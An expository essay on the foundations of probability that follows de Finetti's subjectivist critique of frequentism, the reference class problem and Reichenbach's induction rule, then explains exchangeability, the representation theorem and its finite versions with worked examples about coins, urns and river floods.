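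The third step is to compare Monsieur A with the other members of the class. If the class has 1,000 members and the person expects 13 deaths, the average of the 1,000 probabilities must be 0.013. This is also Monsieur A's probability only if the person thinks he is as likely to die as the average member. Suppose 200 of the members smoke, and the person gives each smoker a probability of 0.025 and everyone else 0.010. The expected number of deaths is still 5 + 8 = 13, but no member has a probability of 0.013.

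Coherence connects the second step to the third, and the only mathematics is dividing by 1,000. The three judgements are separate, so two people can disagree about one while agreeing on the others. One person might expect mortality to rise and still think Monsieur A typical of his class, while another might expect no change but know that he has a weak heart.

De Finetti compared the procedure with judging the thickness of a sheet of paper from a stack. A single sheet is hard to judge by eye. If a stack of 500 sheets is 50 millimetres high, the average thickness is 0.1 millimetres, and anyone who thinks the sheets are alike will give that as the thickness of each one. If some sheets are card, the average is still correct but may not describe any sheet in the stack. The comparison shows why it helps to consider a group first, since people often judge totals better than single cases. It is less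 apt in one way, because a micrometer can measure a single sheet, whereas on de Finetti's view Monsieur A has no true probability of dying that could be measured.

### One person in several classes

The choice of class can change the answer completely. In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn gave a fanciful example in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, yet an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving there would expect harm if he used the first figure and benefit if he used the second. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, where the reference class is the group of events whose frequency someone uses to judge a single event.

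The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who like von Mises defined probability as a limiting frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Venn's Englishman, this would be English people with tuberculosis, if there are reliable statistics on them. Often there are none, and the figures for the wider classes are of very little use for estimating the death rate among people who belong to both. Suppose that 13 of the 1,000 people in Monsieur A's age group and 25 of the 1,000 miners in his district will die this year, and that he is one of 100 people in both groups. Between 0 and 13 of those 100 could die, so their death rate could be anywhere from 0 to 130 per 1,000. Narrowing the class further eventually leaves only Monsieur A. The frequency will then be either 0 or 1, and nobody will know which until the year is over.

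In other cases it is hard to say which events belong in the class. Taroni and colleagues quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who asked how a frequency could give the probability that a defendant is guilty and thought the idea preposterous in a courtroom. The relevant series might be the same case before different juries, the same jury with different lawyers, all Scottish criminal cases, or only those for the same offence.

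Statistical guarantees about error rates have the same difficulty. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, De Finetti (1951) imagined a factory inspector who accepts every hundredth item in a series where all the items are defective. Only 1 per cent of the inspector's decisions are wrong, which satisfies a rule that allows errors in up to 5 per cent, but every accepted item is defective. A customer who has just received one needs to know the error rate among accepted items, which is 100 per cent. De Finetti agreed that the guarantee was correct as stated, but objected to the stronger meaning that most people would want to give it. In his view, that meaning required some prior opinion about the quality of the items.

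Monsieur A's two rates do not conflict for a subjectivist, because each restricts only an average. The probabilities assigned to the people in his age group must average 0.013 and those assigned to the miners 0.025, and many sets of probabilities satisfy both conditions. The rates conflict only for someone who insists that Monsieur A's probability must equal the frequency in every class he belongs to. In his third step, de Finetti removes that requirement by leaving Monsieur A's probability to the judgement of whoever makes the comparison.

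Alan Hájek, a philosopher and critic of frequentism, doubts that this solves the problem. He argued in 2007 that every interpretation of probability informative enough to guide people faces some version of the reference class problem, and that those that escape it, including the most permissive kind of subjectivism, do so by giving no advice about which probabilities to hold. This fairly describes de Finetti's procedure, which identifies the opinions someone needs in order to reach a number for Monsieur A but doesn't supply them. A frequentist who picks one class and reports its rate is in the same position, though, and has left the choice unexplained.

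### The detour through a limit

In 1933 de Finetti argued that frequentists who try to reduce the role of judgement by using a limiting frequency replace one subjective step with two. They must estimate the limit from the results so far and then use it to predict the next trial, although no finite set of results, past or future, affects the limit. He thought that neither step was justified, and that the answers came out right only because the second step reversed the first.

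He also explained why calculating with limits causes no obvious trouble. Limiting frequencies, where they exist, obey the same laws of addition and multiplication as probabilities, so calculations with either give the same result. But replacing probabilities with limits gains nothing and makes the quantity that people have to judge more obscure. Observers could in principle count the floods in the next thousand years, unlike the limit. In a 1935 paper that Taroni and colleagues quote, de Finetti called the limit an "intermediate conclusion" with no practical value of its own, since people ultimately want to justify a forecast about single events.

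In 1932 the German mathematician Erich Kamke tried to simplify von Mises's theory by keeping the limit and dropping the requirement that no gambling system should work. De Finetti replied with the example of a roulette player who attends irregularly. Suppose experience of roulette makes it certain that the frequency of black tends to 1/2. The same must then be certain for the spins the player happens to see, and for any other infinite list of spins chosen in advance, because nothing in the evidence favours one list over another. No such list could therefore consist entirely of black results. But if black came up infinitely often, the spins on which it did so would form an infinite list of only black results. Black could therefore come up only finitely often, which contradicts the limit of 1/2.

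Wald later avoided this contradiction by restricting the rules to a countable set. The player still has to assume that their attendance follows one of the permitted rules, or at least behaves as if it did. This is an assumption about how the spins they saw relate to the others, much like the comparison of Monsieur A with the rest of his class.

Statisticians routinely assume that an event has the same unknown probability in every trial. In the 1951 paper, de Finetti wrote that he had never understood what this could mean to a frequentist, for whom only the whole series has a probability. He compared theories that try to reach probabilities without starting from anyone's opinion to perpetual-motion machines, which are supposed to draw energy from nothing. His criticism applies to anyone who claims to derive a forecast from a record alone. Limits can still be useful as intermediate quantities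 in calculations. They can save a lot of work, as the height of the stack of paper does, provided that nobody mistakes the intermediate quantity for the one being sought, such as the thickness of a sheet.

### Hájek's arguments

De Finetti's objections concern using frequencies to make forecasts, while Hájek asks whether probability could be a frequency at all. He published fifteen arguments against the finite version of the view that it is in 1997, and fifteen against the infinite version in 2009. He accepts that frequencies are evidence about probabilities and denies only that they are the same thing.

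On the finite version, the number of trials limits the values that a probability can take. A coin that is tossed three times and then melted down can have a probability of heads of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but not 1/2. If it is tossed only once, heads is either certain or impossible. A more damaging consequence is that a frequency can never be misleading. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten and the probability is the frequency among those tosses, the coin is biased by definition, whereas people ordinarily say that a fair coin may do this by luck. Gini could reply that he meant the frequency among all the relevant cases, not just those observed so far. This allows a sample to be misleading, but the restriction on possible values remains, and a complete set of cases still cannot have an unusual frequency.

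The infinite version avoids the restriction by defining probability as the limit the frequency would approach if the trials went on forever. Hájek objects that there may be no fact about what this limit would be. A fair coin tossed endlessly could land heads every time, or produce frequencies that never settle down. Such results have probability 0 by the strong law of large numbers, but the law already uses the concept of probability that the limit is supposed to define. A real coin would also eventually wear away, so the definition makes its probability depend on how coins would behave in a very different world.

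A limiting frequency also depends on the order of the trials. If heads comes up on every odd-numbered toss and tails on every even-numbered one, the limiting frequency of heads is 1/2 when the tosses are listed in order of time. Listing them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, still includes every toss exactly once but raises the limiting frequency of heads to 2/3. A frequentist can answer that time is the natural order for tosses, but Monsieur A's class has no natural order, even if one imagines it extended without end. Its members could be listed by date of birth, height or surname, and each order might give a different limit.

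Von Mises's comparison with the infinite lines of geometry does not answer this last objection. A long enough finite line behaves like an infinite one for most practical purposes. But the results of any finite series of tosses are compatible with every possible limit, so no finite series approximates an infinite one in the same way.

### Two frequentist replies

Von Mises's refusal to give single events a probability causes few problems for an insurer. A company with 1,000 similar policies can set its premiums from the expected 13 deaths without knowing which customers will die. But Monsieur A needs to know whether the policy is worth buying, and von Mises's theory gives him no probability for his own death.

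This year's claims will happen only once, so the event that they exceed the insurer's reserves is also a single event. To give it a probability, von Mises would have to place this year in a collective of similar years, and the insurer would face the same questions about that class as Monsieur A does about his. De Finetti made this point in 1935, when he described a forecast about a finite group as "still of single events".

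Reichenbach said more than von Mises about single events. He allowed people to use the frequency in a class as a rating for a bet on one of its members, though he regarded this as a transferred sense of "probability". He also tried to justify projecting frequencies into the future without claiming to know that the future would resemble the past. His rule was to estimate the limiting frequency by the frequency observed so far, m successes in n trials, and correct the estimate as new results arrive.

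Reichenbach set out the argument in *Experience and Prediction* in 1938. He admits that the frequency may have no limit, in which case no method can find one. If there is a limit, then by definition the observed frequency must eventually come as close to it as anyone likes and stay that close. If a clairvoyant can predict the limit by some other method, people can apply Reichenbach's rule to a record of the clairvoyant's successes and learn to trust the predictions. Projecting frequencies must therefore succeed in the long run if any method does, so anyone who wants to make predictions has nothing to lose by trying it.

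This avoids de Finetti's comparison with perpetual motion, because Reichenbach does not claim to get knowledge of the future from nothing. The defence is also valid for the aim he sets, but it does not single out his rule, because infinitely many others have the same property. One such rule estimates the limit as (m + 810)/(n + 900). With 10 floods in 100 years, Reichenbach's rule gives 0.10 and the second rule gives 820/1,000, or 0.82. After a million years with floods in 10 per cent of them, the second rule's estimate falls to about 0.1007, and the two rules approach the same limit whenever there is one. Changing the two added numbers can produce any estimate between 0 and 1 from the town's record, and the resulting rule must still succeed if any does.

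Reichenbach knew of such rivals and preferred his own rule for its simplicity, arguing that the choice made no difference in the end. But the choice matters a great deal to a town deciding whether to build a flood wall this year. Reichenbach's former student Wesley Salmon tried to exclude the rivals by adding conditions, such as requiring the estimates for all possible outcomes to add up to 1. That condition eliminates some rivals, but the rule that assigns a probability of 0.82 to a flood satisfies it by assigning 0.18 to no flood.

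Even Reichenbach's rule does not guarantee an accurate estimate at any particular time. In a series of a million failures followed by endless successes, the limiting frequency is 1, but someone following the rule would estimate it as 0 after a million trials, 0.5 after two million and 0.9 after ten million. The estimate converges, as Reichenbach said it would, but no fixed number of trials guarantees an estimate close to the limit in every series that has one.

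A rule can also find the limiting frequency without predicting the next event. In the series 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., Reichenbach's rule soon settles near the correct limit of 1/2, while someone who notices the alternation and trusts it to continue predicts every result correctly. Reichenbach could apply the rule only to the trials that follow a 0, where the frequency of ones is 1, but a forecaster would first have to decide which trials to count, just as the person judging Monsieur A had to choose a class.

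## How exchangeability turns past frequencies into forecasts

De Finetti's explanation of why people rely on frequencies starts from the judgement that the order of the results does not matter. A series of trials is *exchangeable* for a person if the probability they give to any record depends only on how many successes it contains, not on where they fall. A "success" is whichever outcome the person is counting, such as a flood. A forecaster who uses the last result to predict the next one has judged instead that order matters.

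### When order makes no difference

Three yes-or-no trials have eight possible records, written with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The records fall into four groups by number of successes, and an exchangeable opinion gives every record in a group the same probability. The last two columns show two such opinions.

| Successes | Records | Independent tosses: probability of each record | Pólya's urn: probability of each record |
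|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The first opinion is that the tosses of a coin are independent and that heads always has probability 1/2. The second is about draws from an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each drawn ball goes back along with another of the same colour. If red is a success, the record 110 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and 101 has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12.

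The probability of success on the first trial is 1/2 under both opinions, but the forecasts differ after two successes. For the coin, the probability of a third success is still 1/2, or 1/8 ÷ (1/8 + 1/8). For the urn, it rises to 3/4, or 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12). Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026) stress in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* that someone who regards trials as strictly independent can learn nothing about later ones from earlier ones, whereas exchangeability is a weaker condition that allows learning. Independent trials with a constant probability are also exchangeable, but they are the special case in which past results don't change the forecast.

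Exchangeability reduces the number of judgements a person has to make. Poirier (2010) points out in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* that a complete opinion about N yes-or-no trials normally takes 2ᴺ − 1 numbers, but an exchangeable one takes only N. For ten trials, that means 10 numbers instead of 1,023.

Poirier also quotes a remark from a statistics textbook by Andrew Gelman and colleagues that the less people know about a problem, the more confidently they can claim exchangeability. This is true of balls that nobody can tell apart, but it is less convincing for a series in time. A resident who doesn't know whether the river has changed over the past century may well think that the last ten years are a better guide than the first ten, and that opinion is not exchangeable. For it to be exchangeable, the resident would have to judge that the dates don't matter,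 not just be unsure how they matter.

### The representation theorem

One way to form an exchangeable opinion is to average several independent ones. Suppose someone is about to toss a bent coin and thinks it equally likely that heads has a constant probability of 0.3 or of 0.7. For this person, any record with r heads in n tosses has the probability

½ × 0.3ʳ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ʳ + ½ × 0.7ʳ × 0.3ⁿ⁻ʳ.

The expression depends only on r and n, so the opinion is exchangeable. The tosses are not independent, because each head makes the higher value more credible. After seven heads in ten tosses, the weight on the higher value has risen from 0.5 to about 0.967, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.967 × 0.7 + 0.033 × 0.3, or about 0.687.

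De Finetti proved that all exchangeable opinions about an endless series have this form, if the average may include any number of values between 0 and 1. This is his *representation theorem*. In symbols, for every record with r successes in n trials,

P(record) = ∫₀¹ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(θ).

Here θ is a possible constant probability of success. The *mixing distribution* F spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible values of θ, and the integral is the weighted average. For the bent coin, F puts half the weight on 0.3 and half on 0.7. For Pólya's urn, F spreads the weight evenly from 0 to 1, so the average of θ²(1 − θ) is 1/12 and the average of θ³ is 1/4, as in the table.

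Statisticians who believe in chances read the formula as describing a series with a fixed but unknown chance θ, with F as the prior opinion about it. De Finetti rejected this reading because he held that a probability is a person's own degree of belief, not an unknown quantity to be estimated. His theorem still let him keep the calculation, because anyone who judges an endless series exchangeable is committed to some mixing distribution, whether or not they have ever thought about θ. As Poirier puts it, the existence of the prior is a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption. Whether this makes chance unnecessary is a separate dispute.

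### Why the theorem holds

Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* gives a short proof for yes-or-no trials. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) traces its central idea to a simple proof by the statisticians David Heath and William Sudderth. The idea is that draws from a large urn behave almost like trials with a constant probability.

Consider the first N trials of the series, where N is much larger than n, and suppose that R of them are successes. By exchangeability, every arrangement of R successes among N trials is equally probable. The trials therefore behave like draws without replacement from an urn of N balls, R of them marked "success". The probability that the first n draws produce a particular record with r successes is

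A person treats trials as exchangeable when the probability they give to a sequence of outcomes depends on how many successes it contains and not on their order. Suppose they judge N trials exchangeable and are certain that exactly R will succeed. Their probability that the first n trials will produce a particular sequence with r successes is then [R(R − 1)...(R − r + 1)] × [(N − R)(N − R − 1)...(N − R − n + r + 1)] / [N(N − 1)...(N − n + 1)]. If they are unsure of R, they average this expression over its possible values, weighting each by the probability they give it. After observing the first n trials, they update those weights by Bayes' theorem and forecast the next trial by averaging (R − r)/(N − n) over the updated weights. The forecast therefore depends on their initial opinion about R as well as the observed frequency. If they think the process has changed, they may no longer judge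 past and future trials exchangeable, and this calculation would not apply.

Nobody knows R in advance, so the person's probability for the record is exactly the average of this expression, weighted by their probabilities for each value of R.

As N grows with the share of successes, R/N, fixed at θ, the expression approaches θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ, because removing a few balls from a large urn hardly changes its composition. If 70 per cent of the balls are successes, the probability of drawing success, success, failure is 0.175 with ten balls and about 0.1472 with a thousand. With replacement it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147.

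The weights also have to converge as N grows. For each N, the person's probabilities for the frequency R/N form a distribution between 0 and 1, and by Eduard Helly's theorem some subsequence of these distributions converges to a limit, F. This mixing distribution is therefore an idealised version of the person's opinion about the frequency in a very long but finite run of trials, which anyone could bet on.

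### The forecast after r successes

We can derive the forecast for the next trial without the theorem. Suppose n trials have produced r successes, and the person regards these trials and the next as exchangeable. Let ω₍ᵣ₎ and ω₍ᵣ₊₁₎ be the probabilities they gave beforehand to exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes among the n + 1 trials.

If the next trial is a failure, the full record will be one of those with r successes, which share the probability ω₍ᵣ₎ equally. If it is a success, the full record will be one of those with r + 1 successes, which share ω₍ᵣ₊₁₎ equally. There are (n − r + 1)/(r + 1) times as many records with r + 1 successes as with r. Writing ρ for the ratio ω₍ᵣ₎/ω₍ᵣ₊₁₎, the odds of failure against success on the next trial are ρ(n − r + 1) to r + 1. The probability of success is therefore

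A person who judges a series of trials exchangeable gives the same probability to every sequence of a given length with the same number of successes, whatever their order. After r successes in n trials, that person's probability of success on the next trial is

(r + 1) / (r + 1 + ρ(n − r + 1)) = (r + 1) / (n + 2 + (n − r + 1)(ρ − 1)),

where ρ is the probability they initially gave to exactly r successes in n + 1 trials, divided by the probability they initially gave to exactly r + 1. The forecast therefore depends on their initial opinions, through ρ, as well as on the observed frequency. If ρ = 1, it is (r + 1) / (n + 2), which is close to the observed frequency r/n when n is large. The formula applies only if they judge the next trial exchangeable with the earlier ones, which they may not do if they think the process has changed.

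The longer form on the right, which de Finetti used in his 1937 lectures, shows when a forecast will follow the frequency. If ρ is 1, the last term in the denominator vanishes and the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession*. For the river, with 10 floods in 100 years, it gives 11/102, or about 0.108. For long records, the rule gives almost the same forecast as the frequency.

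The condition ρ = 1 means that the person originally thought r and r + 1 successes equally likely. It holds for every record if they thought every total from 0 to n + 1 equally likely. Poirier attributes this assumption to Thomas Bayes, and it corresponds to a uniform mixing distribution. But the forecast from any one record depends only on the probabilities they gave to two neighbouring totals. Someone who thinks extreme totals very unlikely can still reach a forecast close to Laplace's figure if they originally thought, say, 10 and 11 floods in 101 years about equally likely.

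The same formula covers independent tosses. Someone certain that a coin is fair considers seven heads in eleven tosses exactly twice as probable as eight. After seven heads in ten tosses, ρ is therefore 2 and the forecast is 8/(12 + 4) = 0.5. This person's ρ exactly cancels the effect of the observed frequency in the formula.

### Two people with the same record

Most opinions about a coin lie between indifference among all totals and certainty that it is fair. Statisticians often describe them with the *beta distributions*, a family of mixing distributions with two adjustable positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The weight at θ is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and after *r* successes in *n* trials the forecast is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). This is the frequency of success in the record after adding *a* successes and *b* failures. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, and Pólya's urn produces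 the others if it starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones.

Suppose one person has a uniform mixing distribution for a coin and another has Beta(50, 50), which puts about 95 per cent of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Both would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth 1 euro if the first toss lands heads. After seven heads in ten tosses, the first person's forecast is 8/12 = 0.667 and the second's is 57/110 = 0.518. Before the tosses, the second person thought seven heads in eleven about 1.86 times as probable as eight. This ratio, ρ, is close to the value of 2 for someone certain that the coin is fair.

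The physicist E. T. Jaynes, quoted in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007), illustrated the same difference with a penny and Mars. He gave a probability of about 1/2 both to heads on an honest penny and to there having once been life on Mars. Five tails in a row would not change the first figure, but one new fact about Mars could change the second completely. Porta Mana and colleagues add a trickster's coin, which always lands the same way, though the observer doesn't know which. The probability of heads starts at 1/2 and goes to 0 or 1 after one toss. Before the first toss, a bet on heads has the same price for both coins, but the honest coin's mixing distribution is concentrated near 1/2, while the trickster's has half its weight at 0 and half at 1.

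### When opinions come together

With more tosses, the first two people's forecasts get closer together. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, their forecasts are 701/1,002 and 750/1,100. The next table also includes someone with a much firmer opinion and someone who is certain that the coin is fair.

| Mixing distribution | No tosses | 7 heads in 10 | 700 in 1,000 | 70,000 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
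| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.682 | 0.700 |
| Beta(50,000, 50,000) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.600 |
| All weight on 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Porta Mana and colleagues state that two people who see the same results will tend towards the same forecast if their mixing distributions have the same *support*, which roughly means that they rule out the same values of θ. If neither rules out values near the frequency at which the results settle, both forecasts approach that frequency. The first three people in the table will therefore agree eventually, but the fourth will never agree with them because their mixing distribution puts all its weight on 0.5.

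Ruling out less than that can also prevent agreement. The person who thought the bent coin's probability of heads was either 0.3 or 0.7 will forecast almost exactly 0.7 after a long run in which 90 per cent of the tosses land heads. More tosses with heads at the same rate will only bring the forecast closer to 0.7.

Even people whose forecasts must eventually agree can disagree for an arbitrarily long time, since a and b can be arbitrarily large. The odd rule from the previous section, (m + 810)/(n + 900), which gave the town a figure of 0.82, is the forecast of someone with the mixing distribution Beta(810, 90). This person regards the river's years as exchangeable and is coherent. Exchangeability does not exclude the rule, but it implies that anyone who follows it must have been almost certain, before seeing the record, that the river floods in about nine years out of ten. Hardly anyone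 in the town would accept that opinion as their own, so they have a reason to reject the rule, and Reichenbach's argument could not provide that reason.

With countable additivity, anyone who regards an endless series as exchangeable is certain that its frequency will settle at some limit. Poirier notes that this commits them to believing in the limit "in his/her personal world, not necessarily in the physical universe." If the frequency keeps drifting, two people with beta distributions will still come to agree because both follow the overall frequency, so their agreement is not evidence that the forecast is good.

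### Learning without correcting a mistake

Someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.667 after seeing seven heads in ten tosses already held, before the first toss, a conditional probability of 0.667 for heads given those results. Once the results are in, that conditional probability applies, but the opinion it belongs to has not changed. In his 1937 lectures, De Finetti therefore rejected the idea that the person has corrected a wrong probability in the light of experience.

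De Finetti gave the example of someone who holds ticket 2374 in a lottery with 10,000 tickets, where the winning number is drawn one digit at a time. The holder starts with a probability of 1/10,000. As 2, 3 and 7 appear, this rises to 1/1,000, 1/100 and 1/10, and when the last digit turns out to be 9, it drops to 0. The holder never has a reason to say that the previous figure was wrong when they gave it. The same should hold for a run of heads. A probability of 0.5 correctly expressed the person's opinion before the tosses, and 0.667 correctly expresses the same opinion after them.

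De Finetti's account assumes that people will adopt their earlier conditional probabilities when the time comes. Coherence among the prices they name today does not force them to, but the philosopher David Lewis devised a betting argument for doing so. Suppose someone uses the probabilities of Pólya's urn, which give two successes in the first two trials a probability of 1/3 and a third success after them a probability of 3/4. They also announce that after two successes they will price a 1-euro ticket on the third at 60 cents. An opponent sells them two tickets. The first costs 75 cents and pays 1 euro for a third success, with the price refunded unless the first two trials succeed. The second costs 4 cents and pays 12 cents if the first two trials succeed. If both trials succeed, the opponent buys back the first ticket for 60 cents, and the person has lost 15 + 4 − 12 = 7 cents. Otherwise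 the person has lost 4 cents.

This trap works only if an opponent can predict how a person will change their prices. Someone who sees ten tosses alternate between heads and tails, and then drops exchangeability because of a pattern they had never considered, gives an opponent no chance to prepare the bets. De Finetti could answer that such a person must have allowed for patterns all along, and that exchangeability only approximated their real opinion. This answer is consistent, but it makes the claim that learning never corrects an opinion hard to test, because any apparent correction could be explained by saying that the original opinion was more complicated than it seemed. The answer is more useful as advice that people who would change their forecast after seeing an alternating record should not start from an exchangeable opinion.

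De Finetti admitted that the principle of induction cannot be proved in general. He showed instead that if a person judges the trials exchangeable and has no strong preference between neighbouring totals, their forecast after a long record must be close to the observed frequency. The mathematics does not require anyone to make either judgement. Lijoi and colleagues describe this approach as replacing the principle that the future will resemble the past, which they trace to David Hume, with a symmetry in a person's probabilities.

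Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. De Finetti assumed a person who already expects this, in one particular sense, and showed what that person must conclude from a given record. Poirier lists a solution to Hume's problem of induction among the theorem's benefits, which seems too generous, and concedes that nothing guarantees the resulting predictions will turn out well. Porta Mana and colleagues accept de Finetti's mathematics but find his starting point unsatisfying. Scientists usually have reasons, often important physical ones, for treating trials as alike, and de Finetti's approach leaves those reasons outside the formal theory. Porta Mana and colleagues include them by assigning probabilities to the different circumstances that might lie behind the results.

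### Series that come to an end

The representation theorem requires an infinite series, or at least an opinion that the person could extend to a series of any length. Many exchangeable series cannot be extended in this way. In the simplest example, someone draws both balls without replacement from an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Red then black has probability 1/2, as does black then red, so the draws are exchangeable. If the opinion were a mixture of independent trials, each with chance θ of red, the probability of red then black would be an average of θ(1 − θ), which is never more than 1/4 and so cannot equal 1/2.

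Adding a third exchangeable draw is also impossible. The first two draws always differ, so exchangeability would require every pair to differ, but with only two possible colours, at least two of the three results must match. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) makes the same point about any urn emptied completely.

In such a series, a success can lower the probability of further successes. The observer of the council vote knows that six of the ten councillors supported the motion but cannot tell them apart. After learning that one councillor voted for it, the observer lowers the probability for the next from 6/10 to 5/9. The same happens with cards drawn from a pack. It cannot happen in an infinite exchangeable series, where the probability of a second success after a first is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ. This is never less than the average of θ, which is the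 probability of the first success. The forecast formula still applies to the council because it needs only n + 1 exchangeable trials. After five votes in favour among nine councillors, ρ is 0, since the total cannot be five, and the formula gives 6/(11 − 5) = 1 for the tenth.

The theorem holds exactly for finite series if the weights may be negative. For the urn with two balls, a weight of 2 on θ = 1/2 and weights of −1/2 on θ = 0 and θ = 1 give the right probability for every record. Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, calls this result a mathematical curiosity, and a negative weight cannot be anyone's degree of belief.

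Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published a more useful finite version in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Suppose a person regards n yes-or-no trials as exchangeable. Then some mixture of independent trials gives every event concerning the first k trials a probability within 4k/n of the one the person assigns. For the first 10 of 1,000 trials, the difference is at most 0.04. With c possible outcomes instead of two, the bound is 2ck/n, and with no limit on the number of outcomes, it is k(k − 1)/n.

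The proof again compares two ways of drawing from an urn, as *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) explains. Given the total number of successes in n trials, the first k trials are like draws without replacement from an urn of n balls. Putting each ball back before drawing the next would make the draws independent, and if k is small compared with n, this changes very little because the same ball would seldom come up twice. Diaconis and Freedman also showed that no bound can shrink faster. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) cites their lower bound, under which the gap between drawing with and without replacement grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn.

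Vovk examines the case where k equals n, so the length is fixed and nothing is assumed about further trials. For an infinite series, no statistical test can distinguish exchangeability from independence with a constant distribution, in the sense that data which count against one count equally against the other. For a fixed length, the two can differ greatly. Suppose seven observations, each a whole number from 1 to 7, all turn out to be different. Someone with an exchangeable opinion may have been certain of this, for instance because they shuffled seven cards numbered 1 to 7. If the observations are independent and have the same distribution, the probability of seven different numbers is at most 7!/7⁷, or about 0.6 per cent. For N observations, each a whole number from 1 to N, the upper bound is N!/Nᴺ, which shrinks exponentially as N grows.

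The gap is much smaller for yes-or-no trials, where it grows only in proportion to the square root of N, but it can still matter. Vovk gives the example of 1,000 coin tosses that produce exactly 500 heads. An exchangeable opinion can give this total a probability of 1, as when someone draws every ball from an urn of 500 red and 500 black balls. An opinion that treats the tosses as independent with a constant probability of heads can give it at most about 2.52 per cent, and the same limit holds for any mixture of such opinions. Kolmogorov thought that endless series had no place in applications because nobody observes one. Vovk agrees when the length is fixed, but he finds a practical use for de Finetti's theorem when results arrive one at a time and nobody has decided when to stop. The theorem then applies if a person judges all the potential results exchangeable, however many there turn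 out to be.

This is a demanding condition for the river. To reduce the error bound for 100 years of floods to 0.01, a resident would have to regard 40,000 years of floods as exchangeable. The bound is only a worst case, and many opinions about 100 years are exact mixtures without being extended to a longer series. But residents who justify their mixing distribution by imagining a very long series of similar years have to believe that the river, its catchment and its climate would stay the same for tens of thousands of years, in every way that affects the order of the floods.

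## Why the same record supports different forecasts when a process changes

A resident who thinks logging has altered the river will not judge the last hundred years exchangeable with the next year. The resident's probabilities must still be coherent, but coherence permits far more opinions than exchangeability does. Unless the resident replaces exchangeability with some other judgement, the record does not limit the next forecast.

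### Any record, any forecast

For any finite record of n trials and any number q from 0 to 1, a person can coherently give the record a positive probability and then give success on the next trial the probability q. For example, the person could treat the first n trials as independent tosses of a fair coin, and the next trial as an independent toss of a different coin that lands heads with probability q.

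On this opinion, each of the 2ⁿ possible records has probability 1/2ⁿ. A given record followed by a success has probability q/2ⁿ, and the same record followed by a failure has probability (1 − q)/2ⁿ. These probabilities are never negative and sum to 1 over all the records, so the opinion is coherent. Dividing q/2ⁿ by 1/2ⁿ gives the probability of success after the record, which is q. Someone who knows that the coins will be switched after n tosses could even sensibly hold this opinion.

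The record gives no reason to prefer one value of q to another. Every opinion of this kind assigns the record the same probability, 1/2ⁿ, and by Bayes's theorem a record changes the relative weights of two opinions only if they assign it different probabilities. Someone who at first thought q = 0.1 and q = 0.9 equally credible will still think so after the hundredth toss. The next toss will favour one of them, but one can then construct opinions in the same way that first differ on the toss after that.

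The person in this example learns nothing from the first n trials, but the same point holds for someone who does learn from them. That person could regard the first n trials as exchangeable, with a uniform mixing distribution, and adjust their forecasts in response to the observed frequency as the results come in. They could still give trial n + 1 any probability, provided they thought it unrelated to the earlier trials.

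A forecast from a record is a conditional probability. Coherence requires it to equal the probability of the record followed by a success, divided by the probability of the record alone. The record determines neither probability, so a past frequency constrains a forecast only when someone also judges how the next trial is related to the earlier ones. Taroni and colleagues quote Roger Cooke's remark that subjective probabilities often agree with frequencies because people "regard the past as relevant for the future in a special way".

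Such a judgement can also apply to some records and not others. *Predictive distributions that mimic frequencies over a restricted subdomain* (2019) examines exchangeable opinions that make the forecast equal the observed frequency only within a certain range. In one example, a person will forecast a/100 after a successes in 100 trials if a is from 25 to 60. Exchangeability also fixes some of their forecasts after fewer trials. After 99 trials, the forecast must equal the frequency for totals from 25 to 59, and the top of this range falls by one with each trial removed. After 65 trials, only a total of 25 remains in the range, and the forecast must then be 25/65, or about 0.38. With fewer than 65 trials, the forecast need not equal the frequency.

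### Five blocks of trials

Suppose 100 trials come in five successive blocks of 20, with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 successes. At least four forecasts for the sixth block are easy to defend.

| Opinion | Assumption | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Full exchangeability | The order of the trials makes no difference | 41/102 = 0.40 |
| Last block only | The next trial is like the last 20, and the first 80 no longer matter | 13/22 = 0.59 |
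| Straight-line trend | The probability rises by 0.10 per block and will do so again | 0.70 |
| Five-block cycle | The sixth block repeats the conditions of the first | 5/22 = 0.23 |

The fractions come from applying the rule of succession to whichever trials the person considers relevant. If the blocks had come in the opposite order, from 12 successes down to 4, someone who treated all the trials as exchangeable would still forecast 0.40, while someone who used only the last block would forecast 0.23 and someone who extended the trend would forecast 0.10.

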